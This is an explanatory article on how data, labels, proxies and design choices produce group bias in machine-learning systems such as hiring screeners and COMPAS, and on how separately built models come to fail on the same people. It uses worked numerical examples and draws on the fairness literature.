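# How Training Data and Design Choices Bias Machine-Learning Systems, and Why Separate Systems Make the Same Mistakes

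## How a learning system is built and how its errors are measured

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to read scans. Over 90% of US employers use an algorithm to screen or rank job applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have found two problems with these systems. A system may treat groups of people differently, for instance by rejecting more of the good applicants of one race than of another. Several systems, even ones that different companies built, may also make mistakes about the same people, so someone whom one system misjudges gains little by trying another.

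### From past applications to a decision

A hypothetical insurance company gets about 2,000 applications for each claims handler opening. Its recruiters can read perhaps a tenth of them, so it decides to build a résumé screener.

The company starts by collecting past cases, in this example the résumés of people who applied over the last five years. Someone has to decide which years and offices to include, and whether to keep the applicants the company rejected, since it knows nothing about their work. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, divide building a system into stages and describe this one as selecting a population. They add that engineers often skip this stage and use an existing dataset.

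Each past case then needs a label, the recorded answer that the model will learn to predict. The label could be "hired" or "not hired", or, for the people the company took on, the rating that a manager gave them after a year. Neither is a direct measure of how well someone handles claims. Suresh and Guttag distinguish a human assessment of a candidate's quality from the candidate's actual qualification. The company cares about qualification, but its records contain assessments. The manager's rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else.

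Deciding what the label records means choosing the target, which is what the model predicts. The company could choose the manager's rating, whether the person stayed two years, or the number of claims closed in a week, and each target would favour a somewhat different set of people. The company also has to choose the input features, the facts about each applicant that go into the model. Years of experience and earlier job titles are obvious candidates. It is less obvious whether to include a postcode or a graduation year, and a person has to decide that too.

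The hiring vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, illustrates how much choice developers have at these stages. Its features are measurements of how applicants play 12 or 16 online games, rather than information from résumés. Pymetrics treats these measurements as signs of traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, it uses at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of good candidates, and random profiles from its database as counter-examples. A "good" candidate is therefore, roughly, someone who plays like the people already doing the job. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples.

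Training is the step that the computer carries out. Engineers pick a form of model, which is a formula $f$ with many adjustable numbers in it, and a loss function $J$, which sets a penalty for the gap between the model's score $f(x)$ for an applicant with features $x$ and that applicant's label $y$. The computer adjusts the numbers to make the average penalty over the $n$ past cases as small as it can:

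$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

People choose the form of the model, the penalty, and the measure used to compare versions. They also hold back some past cases as a test set and try the finished model on them, since a model can do very well on the cases it was trained on and badly on new ones.

The system produces a score, commonly between 0 and 1. The company needs a decision, so someone sets a cut-off. The mathematics doesn't determine the cut-off. A firm that can interview 200 people will set it higher than a firm that can interview 600. In the pymetrics data the cut-off is 0.5, and on average 41.8% of applications fall below it and are marked "do not recommend". Some clients preferred a traffic-light display or five tiers.

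The last stage is use. A recruiter may read every résumé and treat the score as advice, or may open only the résumés that score above the cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions in their data drew 2,404 applications on average, and they argue that no hiring team reads that many. That seems fair for hiring on this scale but would be too strong for small pools, where earlier work they cite found that recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. Use also affects later training, since the people the insurer hires this year become past cases for the next version of its screener.

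### Two meanings of bias

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, a tendency to miss the truth in one direction. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy for everybody is biased in this sense, but it doesn't disadvantage any particular group. In everyday speech, and in most writing about algorithms, "bias" has a social meaning, an unjustified difference in how groups of people fare.

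A system can have social bias without systematic error. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Search results with 5% women would have matched that share, but many people would still have objected to them. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

From here on, "bias" has its social meaning, and "systematic error" refers to what statisticians call bias. The measures below show whether a difference exists and how large it is, but no measurement can establish that the difference is "unjustified", as the definition requires. That takes a separate argument about the job and the people.

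### Measuring one system's errors

Suppose the insurer's screener gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.3, and the company advances everyone who gets 0.8. A hundred people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Suppose also that someone knows which of the 200 would do the job well, although no one knows this in practice.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced (score 0.8), would do the job well | 48 | 32 |
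| Advanced (score 0.8), would not | 12 | 8 |
| Rejected (score 0.3), would do the job well | 12 | 18 |
| Rejected (score 0.3), would not | 28 | 42 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision. It is 60% for group A (48 + 12 out of 100) and 40% for group B (32 + 8 out of 100). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

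In US employment practice, the benchmark for the impact ratio is 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, explains in its guidelines that enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow exceptions, especially when the numbers are small. If only ten people had applied from each group, and six had advanced from A and four from B, the impact ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. "Adverse impact" therefore means an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant, as it is with a hundred applicants in each group. The EEOC announced plans in 2026 to rescind these guidelines, but National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the statute behind them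 would stay in force.

Error rates, unlike selection rates, take account of who would have done the job well. A false negative is a good applicant whom the screener rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of good applicants it rejects. This is 12 out of 60 in group A, or 20%, and 18 out of 50 in group B, or 36%. A false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom the screener advances, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it advances. This is 12 out of 40 in group A, or 30%, and 8 out of 50 in group B, or 16%. Both kinds of error favour group A, because its good and unsuitable applicants are both more likely to advance than those in group B.

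A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 should do the job well. In group A, 48 of the 60 people with that score would do the job well, and in group B 32 of the 40 would, which is 80% in both groups. Among people with the lower score, 0.3, 12 of 40 in group A and 18 of 60 in group B would do well, which is 30% in both. The screener is therefore equally well calibrated for the two groups.

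So the same 200 decisions pass one test and fail others. Everyone with a low score has a 30% chance of being good, whichever group they belong to, and the insurer rejects them all. A larger share of group B has low scores, so the insurer rejects a larger share of that group's good applicants. Suresh and Guttag list several formal definitions of fairness. One of them, demographic parity, requires that predictions not vary with group membership, which in this table would mean equal selection rates. Another, equality of opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, which is equivalent to equal false negative rates. The insurer's screener is perfectly calibrated but violates both definitions. A vendor's claim that a product has passed a fairness test therefore means very little unless the vendor names the test.

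The measures also differ in the data they require. Rejected applicants never do the job, so a real employer does not have the 12 and the 18 in the table's third row. Calculating a selection rate requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups, which is probably part of its appeal to regulators. For example, the rules of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) require every bias audit of an automated hiring tool to calculate selection rates by race or ethnicity and by sex.

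### Errors that several systems share

All of these measures describe one system at a time, but an applicant usually deals with several. An average error rate can hide whether those systems fail the same people. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues imagine ten excellent candidates who all apply to the same three companies, each of which wrongly rejects two of them. The average error rate is the same whether the companies reject different candidates or all reject the same two, leaving those two with no offers.

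| | All three reject the same two | Each rejects a different two |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate of each company | 20% | 20% |
| Offers made in total | 24 | 24 |
| Candidates with three offers | 8 | 4 |
| Candidates with two offers | 0 | 6 |
| Candidates with no offer | 2 | 0 |

An auditor who checked the companies one by one would find the same false negative rate in both columns. But in the left column two excellent people get no offers, while in the right column everybody gets at least two. Toups and colleagues argue that going from no offer to one changes a person's life far more than going from one to two. The same applies to products. If one voice assistant can't understand someone's accent, that person can buy another, as long as there is one that can.

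A shared error is a case that two or more systems get wrong. In the strict sense, they must also get it wrong in the same way. A yes-or-no decision about a good candidate can be wrong in only one way, but two models answering a multiple-choice question can pick different wrong options. Systemic failure is the extreme case, in which every system that a person meets fails that person. When the failure is a rejection, it is called systemic rejection. To find such cases, Toups and colleagues use a failure matrix, which has a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker, with a 1 for each wrong decision and a 0 for each right one. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure. Some such rows will occur by chance. If the three companies erred independently, each on one good candidate in five, all three would reject a given good candidate 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). In the left-hand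 column, all three reject the same 20% of the candidates.

The left-hand column could arise if all three companies bought the same screener. Bommasani and colleagues call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same algorithm or several similar ones. They found 42 pymetrics models that each screened applicants for more than one company. An applicant whom one of these models rejects at one company is also rejected at the others that use it.

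Monoculture and systemic failure can each occur without the other. Three screeners with nothing in common could reject the same two people because both have unusual résumés. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a person whom every algorithm ranks second can end up with no job if each firm has one place and each algorithm ranks a different person first. The paper also considers the opposite case, in which firms share one ranking of the candidates and hire in turn, each taking the best person still available. A candidate whom one firm passes over may be top of the list by the time another firm chooses. A common algorithm is therefore a reason to suspect systemic failure, but confirming it requires counting the people whom every firm rejects.

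Researchers study bias and shared errors in machine-learning systems in several ways. In training experiments, they change the data or a component, rebuild the model and see what changes. This gives good evidence about causes, but only for the models they built. In matched-input tests, they give a finished system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. These tests can show that the name made a difference, but not how the system reached its decision. They developed from studies that sent made-up applications to real employers, the largest of which sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Researchers also give many models the same questions and compare their wrong answers. This measures directly how much the models' errors overlap, but the test questions may not resemble the cases people bring.

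Records of systems in use are the hardest to get, because companies hold them. Researchers cannot tell from one employer's records whether the applicants it rejects are also rejected elsewhere. The pymetrics records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers, so Bommasani and colleagues could follow a person from one employer to another, but only among employers that used pymetrics. Someone whom its models rejected for every position in the records may have found work at a firm that never used it.

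## Why skewed data or a badly chosen target produces a biased model

A screener like the insurer's can come to favour one group because of its data, the target it predicts, or the way engineers built it. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) gave an early account of how this happens. They argued that a model can inherit the prejudices of the people whose past decisions it learns from, and that some of the useful patterns it finds are just old patterns of exclusion. They were responding to claims that data mining takes human prejudice out of decisions. Theorists have since worked out several of the mechanisms in detail, and the remedies differ considerably.

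### Too few examples of one group

Suppose 90% of the insurer's past applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B. Everyone takes a test, and in both groups the scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. In group A, the people who score 50 or more would do the job well. In group B the correct cut-off is 40, perhaps because the test rewards a kind of schooling that fewer of them had. The model has no information about group, so it must use one cut-off, $t$, for everybody. If $t$ lies between 40 and 50, the model wrongly advances the people in A who score between $t$ and 50, and wrongly rejects the people in B who score between 40 and $t$. Its average error is

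$$E(t) = 0.9\cdot\frac{50-t}{100} + 0.1\cdot\frac{t-40}{100}$$

Raising $t$ by one point removes 0.9 percentage points of error in group A and adds 0.1 in group B, so the average error rate keeps falling until $t$ reaches 50. Above 50, errors rise in both groups. The best single cut-off is therefore 50, where the model makes no errors in group A, wrongly rejects 10% of group B, and is 99% accurate overall. Group B's false negative rate is one in six, since 60% of its members are good applicants.

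*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves more generally that when each group's own distribution stays fixed and only the groups' shares change, unequal shares are enough to create a gap. Under certain conditions, the gap grows at least in proportion to how far the majority's share exceeds one half. One condition is that, near the boundary, members of the smaller group are more likely to be good cases than members of the larger group with the same features. People who score between 40 and 50 meet that condition here.

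A model that could tell the groups apart could in principle learn both cut-offs, but training may stop before it does. Most large models learn by gradient descent: the computer starts from arbitrary numbers and repeatedly shifts them a little in whichever direction lowers the average penalty fastest. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the penalty into a majority part $L_1$ and a minority part $L_0$. In their simplest example the model has one adjustable number, $x$, and

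$$L_1 = \frac{x^2}{2}, \qquad L_0 = \frac{\delta(x-c)^2}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is small because the minority is small. The majority part is lowest at $x=0$ and the minority part at $x=c$. Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives $x = \delta c/(1+\delta)$, which for $\delta = 0.01$ is about $0.0099c$, very close to the majority's answer. From a distant starting point, nearly all of the movement is towards fitting the majority. The minority's part matters only at the end, when the slopes are tiny and progress is slow.

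Bachoc and colleagues call a model fitted to the majority alone a "stereotypical predictor". They prove that, for a broad class of penalties and a strong enough imbalance, every solution for the full data has a stereotypical predictor close to it. An engineer who monitors only the average penalty can easily stop training at the stereotypical predictor. In one test on US census data, a model that had reached 90% accuracy overall needed 416% more training to reach 90% on high-income women, who made up 3% of the cases.

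Early training can even make predictions for a minority worse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a model with two features, one that truly bears on the answer and a spurious one that merely agrees with it in a share $\alpha$ of the training cases. The minority here are the cases where the two features conflict. If the features have strengths $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$, the model's initial progress on a conflicting case is

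$$\frac{\beta^c - \beta^s(2\alpha-1)}{2}$$

This is negative whenever $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)$ exceeds $\beta^c$. If the spurious feature agrees with the answer in 90% of cases and is more than 1.25 times as strong as the real one, the model at first does worse than a coin toss on the other 10%. In a related theoretical result for image generators, *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a separate learning time for each class of image, which depends on how common and how varied the class is.

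### Labels that miss more of one group's cases

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients need a certain treatment. In each of two groups, 20% need it. Doctors record the need for 90% of the patients who have it in group A but only 60% in group B, so 18% of group A and 12% of group B are labeled as needing treatment. A model that fits these labels will estimate group B's rate of need as a third lower than group A's, even though the true rates are equal.

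Adding more records doesn't correct the error. With 1,000 patients in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 9 percentage points. With 100,000 in each, it runs from 5.7 to 6.3, which is a narrower range around the same wrong difference. Testing the model on held-out data doesn't expose the error either, because the same doctors supplied those labels. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, warns that models trained on tainted examples appear to perform well under standard evaluation methods.

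Data can be recorded unequally across groups for ordinary reasons. Suresh and Guttag mention that doctors are more likely to miss a condition in women when self-reported pain is a symptom. They also describe a factory that watches one group of workers more closely, finds more mistakes in that group, and so watches it even more closely.

The effect on decisions can be much larger than the fault in the labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a case where even the best possible rule is right only two times in three. Suppose that rule would accept 900 people from group B, of whom 600 are good candidates and 300 are not. If two-thirds of the good candidates are missing from the training data, 200 remain against the 300 others. If the model can tell who is in group B, the rule with the fewest errors on that data rejects the whole group. Mislabelling a smaller share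 of the good candidates has the same effect. If prejudiced assessors mark more than 150 of the 600 as bad, the apparent failures outnumber the successes. A yes-or-no rule gives similar people the same answer, even when only a slight majority of them have that label, so bias against slightly over a quarter of the good candidates can make it reject the whole group.

### An accurate record of the wrong thing

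A label can be recorded accurately and still be a poor measure of what matters. Suppose the insurer's target is the number of claims a handler closes in a week, and a person of skill $q$ closes $q$ routine claims a week. Managers give group A routine claims and group B injury claims, which take 25% longer, so someone in group B with the same skill closes only $0.8q$. If the insurer counts 40 claims a week as good, a person in group A needs a skill of 40 and a person in group B needs 50. In general, if the record is $k$ times the quantity that matters and $k$ differs between groups, a cut-off of $c$ on the record is a cut-off of $c/k$ on that quantity.

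Better record-keeping would have fixed the hospital's labels, but it would not help here, because every count of closed claims is already correct. A US health-care algorithm failed in the same way because it predicted patients' costs instead of their medical need. Suresh and Guttag give the example of using arrests to measure crime. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that the right target is often not obvious and that defining it is the data miner's job. The choice of target can easily look like a technical detail to everyone else.

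### Outcomes that nobody observed

Suppose 1,000 people from group B applied to the insurer, which hired 300, and 240 of them did well. It never saw the other 700 at work, and anywhere from none to all of them might have done well. So the share of good applicants in group B could be anything from 24% (240 out of 1,000) to 94% (940 out of 1,000). The range would be just as wide with 100,000 applicants and the same hiring practice.

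If engineers label the 700 as failures, the model learns to copy the recruiters' decisions. If they leave the 700 out, the model learns only from people who passed the recruiters' filter, even though it will be used to evaluate everyone who applies. It could then overrate or underrate a group's applicants. For example, if recruiters demanded more of group B in interviews, they would have hired only people from that group who were unusually strong for their résumés, and a model trained on those hires might overrate the group's other applicants.

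Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and Blum and Stangl note that it is closely related to their model of missing good candidates. The problem can recur with each new version of a screener, and *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* examines how such repeated filtering moves a model's decision boundary and changes the size of its blind spots. Barocas raises a harder problem. Even for the people an employer hired, the records show only how they did in the workplace as it was, not how they would have done under managers who treated them fairly.

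### Features that stand in for the group

Deleting the column that records group membership can leave much of the gap between groups in place, because other features also carry information about membership. Suppose, in the hospital example, that the two groups are of equal size, with labelled rates of need of 18% for group A and 12% for group B, and that 90% of group A live in the north of a city and 90% of group B in the south. A model given only a patient's postcode will predict a need of 17.4% in the north (0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 12%) and 12.6% in the south. Its average prediction is then 16.9% for group A and 13.1% for group B, a gap of 3.8 percentage points, or 64% of the original 6. Adding a second feature that is equally informative, and independent of the first within each group, raises the remaining share to 78%. A third such feature raises it to 90%.

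Real data contain many such features. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* notes that any rich set of features is likely to encode group membership several times over; for example, zip code, income and ethnicity are closely correlated in the United States. Some proxies, such as the first letter of a surname, are hard to foresee. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and ran short of teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

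Deleting the column can also do harm. In the test-score example, a model that knew each applicant's group could have used cutoffs of 50 for group A and 40 for group B and made no errors. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes a related legal paradox in which a decision-maker must ignore protected categories to avoid treating people differently, but must consider them to avoid unequal results.

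### Choices that engineers make

Some gaps depend on design decisions that don't change the training data, such as the choice of loss function. Average error counts each person equally, so a group with a tenth of the people has a tenth of the influence. Suppose the insurer instead told the computer to minimise the error rate of whichever group fares worse. The two groups' error rates, $(50-t)/100$ and $(t-40)/100$, are equal at $t=45$, and any other cut-off makes one of them larger. Each group would then have a 5% error rate, and overall accuracy would fall from 99% to 95%. Whether this is a good trade-off is debatable, because group A loses more correct decisions than group B gains, and each error in group A advances someone to a job they can't do well.

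Engineers also filter data before training. A blocklist removes any document that contains certain words, which can remove far more of one group's writing than another's. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Algorithmic Bias* describes filters that removed language LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health. Suppose group B wrote 10% of the text and group A wrote the rest. If a filter removes 5% of group A's text and 40% of group B's, group B's share falls to 6.6%.

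Compression makes a finished model smaller and cheaper to run, for example by deleting the adjustable numbers that contribute least to its overall performance. Suppose the insurer's model had learned both cut-offs, using one number to lower the cut-off by 10 points for group B. Deleting that number lowers overall accuracy by only 1%, so it is likely to be deleted, but the whole loss falls on group B. Models that are small from the start have a similar weakness. Bachoc and colleagues conclude that using an undersized model and stopping training early both tend to produce stereotypes.

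The cut-off can widen a gap too. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have positive labels, and a model gives every member of group A a score of 0.6 and every member of group B a score of 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 advances all of group A and nobody from group B, so a 20-point gap in the labels becomes a 100-point gap in the decisions. Researchers call this bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners, defines it as the gap between groups in a model's decisions minus the gap in its training labels, which is 80 percentage points here. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) reports that amplification in image generators rose or fell when only the settings of the procedure that draws images from a fixed model were changed.

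Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, define amplification differently. In their sense, it occurs when a single model trained on everybody has a larger gap in error between groups than separate models trained for each group. By that definition the insurer's whole gap is amplification, since separate models would make no mistakes. They analyze a simple kind of model in which a penalty keeps the adjustable numbers small, and show that amplification can occur even when the two groups are equally large. They also show that a particular penalty size or stopping point in training may be best for avoiding it.

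### Is bias "a data problem"?

In June 2020 Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru argued over how much of a model's bias comes from its data. PULSE, a tool that turns blurry photographs into sharp ones, had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, objected that bias could not be reduced to data. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, LeCun later said he meant that data caused the bias in this case, not that it was the only cause in general.

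More or better-balanced data corrects some biases but not others, so the term "data problem" can mislead. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves after the engineer collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and gives women lower scores. Collecting more ratings of women doesn't help, because the new ratings have the same fault as the old ones. Sampling more people can change who is in the data, but what the data record about them still depends on how the labels are chosen and measured.

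Of the causes of bias, better sampling treats under-representation most directly, but it may not be enough. If a model can use a separate cut-off for each group, more examples of group B help a great deal. With 20 past applicants from group B, the nearest scores on either side of the true cut-off are typically about 10 points apart, so the model can place the cut-off only roughly. With 2,000, they are about a tenth of a point apart. But if the model must use one cut-off for both groups, a balanced sample doesn't remove the errors. With equal numbers from each group, every cut-off from 40 to 50 has the same average error, 5%. Adding still more applicants from group B moves the best cut-off to 40, which shifts the mistakes to group A. Suresh and Guttag use the term "aggregation bias" for applying one rule to groups that need different ones.

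To learn the missing outcomes, the insurer would have to hire a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how they do. That is expensive, and a similar experiment in medicine or criminal justice may be unacceptable. Larger samples don't fix biased labels or a poor target, and they may make the problem of proxies worse, because a model with more data can infer group membership more accurately.

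Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset, and argues that changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. According to a summary by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, the relevant design choices include how long to train the model and whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Both choices can reduce accuracy for groups with few records. *Bias in the Machine?* highlights two conditions that Hooker sets for repairing data. Engineers must know in advance which attributes lead to harm, and they must have complete and reliable labels for them. They rarely have either. Stinson adds that some repairs would be absurd, such as giving children new surnames to fix the data in the Toronto case.

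Changing the training procedure may also correct for a fault in the data. Blum and Stangl asked whether a model could learn the correct rule from data biased against group B if engineers made it satisfy a fairness condition on that same data. They tried the conditions on two faults: missing records of good candidates, and good candidates mislabelled as bad. Equalised odds, in the table, requires both false positive rates and true positive rates to be equal across groups.

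| Correction | Good candidates missing | Good candidates mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity (equal true positive rates) | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalised odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Giving group B's recorded successes more weight | Works | Works | Fails |
| Demographic parity (equal selection rates) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Equality of opportunity works because the faults in the data affect good candidates at random. Those still recorded as good are a representative sample, so the correct rule still accepts the same share of them in each group. A model that rejected all of group B would also have to reject all of group A, which would cause too many errors. Equalised odds fails on mislabelled data because the correct rule accepts the mislabelled people, who count as false positives in group B.

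Equality of opportunity is certain to work if group B makes up no more than a quarter of the population, fewer than a third of the true outcomes depart from the best rule, and the two groups have the same true share of good candidates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate rule is itself fair and robust.

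The data can't confirm the assumption that equal shares of the two groups needed treatment. The hospital's labels would still be 18% for group A and 12% for group B if 20% of group A and 13.3% of group B needed treatment and doctors recorded 90% of the cases in both. Checking the assumption requires separate evidence of how doctors recorded cases in each group.

Design choices therefore matter as well as data: the insurer's data gave a cut-off of 50 with one loss function and 45 with another. Still, in most of these examples, the design seems to do damage only because the groups' data differ in some way. LeCun was probably right that a different set of faces would have changed PULSE's output, but a better design might also have helped with the faces it had. It is more useful for engineers to know which change would help, but theory gives only limited guidance. *Position* (2026) argues that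 nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from the characteristics of its training data, so attempts to make models fairer remain trial and error. Bachoc, Subramonian and their colleagues have made a start, but their results rely on simplified models or on conditions that are hard to check in a real one.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Even with perfect data and careful design, a system usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

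Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share who reoffend, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people rated high risk who do so. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. Since these are a share PPV of everyone it flags, the false alarms number $pN(1-\text{FNR})(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives

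$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups. In the data Chouldechova used, on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. The false positive rate is then 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. To lower the rate for Black defendants to 28% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 60% of Black reoffenders. If a high-risk rating added two years to a sentence, Black defendants who never reoffend would be sentenced to about four months more, on average,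 than white defendants who never reoffend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no ratings. They considered three conditions: that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it also get the same average score in both. Call those two averages $y$ and $x$. In a calibrated system the average score of a whole group equals its base rate, so

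$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with $x=0$ and $y=1$. The insurer's first screener, with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, fits the equation. The base rates were 60% in group A and 50% in group B. Good applicants averaged 0.70 in group A and 0.62 in group B, and unsuitable ones averaged 0.45 and 0.38. Because the base rates differ, no redesign short of perfect prediction could make both pairs of averages equal across the groups while keeping the scores calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result also applies to human judges who assign risk scores.

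Calibration should not automatically take priority over other measures of fairness. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how a score can appear calibrated because its designer left out information, and compares this to redlining, in which lenders refused whole neighbourhoods. If a bank gives everyone in a district the district's average risk, its scores may be perfectly calibrated even though it turns away reliable borrowers it could have identified.

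The base rates may also be inaccurate. Both results treat the recorded outcomes as the truth, but Suresh and Guttag point out that the COMPAS data records rearrest, a proxy for reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. If the true rates were equal, calibration and equal error rates would not have to conflict, and a score calibrated to arrests would overstate the risk Black defendants pose.

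## Why separately built models fail on the same cases

A competitor of the insurer that builds its own résumé screener may still reject many of the same good applicants. Some of this overlap will be due to chance, some may come from data or components the two companies share, and some arises because certain applicants are hard for any screener to judge. It is much easier to measure the overlap than to determine its cause.

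### How far two systems' errors overlap

Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first system gets a case wrong and 0 when it gets it right, and define $E_2$ the same way for the second system. The error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averages of $E_1$ and $E_2$. The rate of joint failure is the average of $E_1E_2$, because that product is 1 only when both systems are wrong.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so joint failure equals $p_1p_2$ plus the covariance. The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore

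$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the rate at which both systems would fail if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If both systems have a 10% error rate, the first term is 1%. With an error correlation of 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of cases.

If two systems have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they can both fail on at most $\min(p_1, p_2)$ of cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.5% of cases, but the overlap could be as high as 5%, and then the weaker system would fail on every case the better one gets wrong. Even then the correlation would be only 0.69, because systems with different error rates can't fail on exactly the same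 set of cases. A correlation that looks moderate can therefore be the highest possible for a given pair of error rates.

Choosing a less correlated second system doesn't always reduce joint failures. Suppose the insurer replaces the second 10% system with one that errs 20% of the time but has a correlation of only 0.3 with the first. Joint failure rises slightly, from 5.5% to 5.6%. Similarly, when Gorbett and colleagues paired language models from different families, the correlation fell noticeably but joint errors barely changed.

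With $k$ systems, the independence baseline for total failure is the product of all the error rates, $p_1p_2\cdots p_k$. Partial failure requires adding up the ways it can happen. For example, the chance that exactly two of three systems fail is

$$p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1(1-p_2)p_3 + (1-p_1)p_2p_3$$

These probabilities, for zero through $k$ failures, form the Poisson-binomial distribution. Toups and colleagues used it as the baseline for commercial speech-recognition services from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% on one set of 2,000 recordings. If their errors were independent, 30.6% of recordings would have no failures, 46.6% would have one, 20.1% two and 2.7% three. All three services actually failed on 12.9%.

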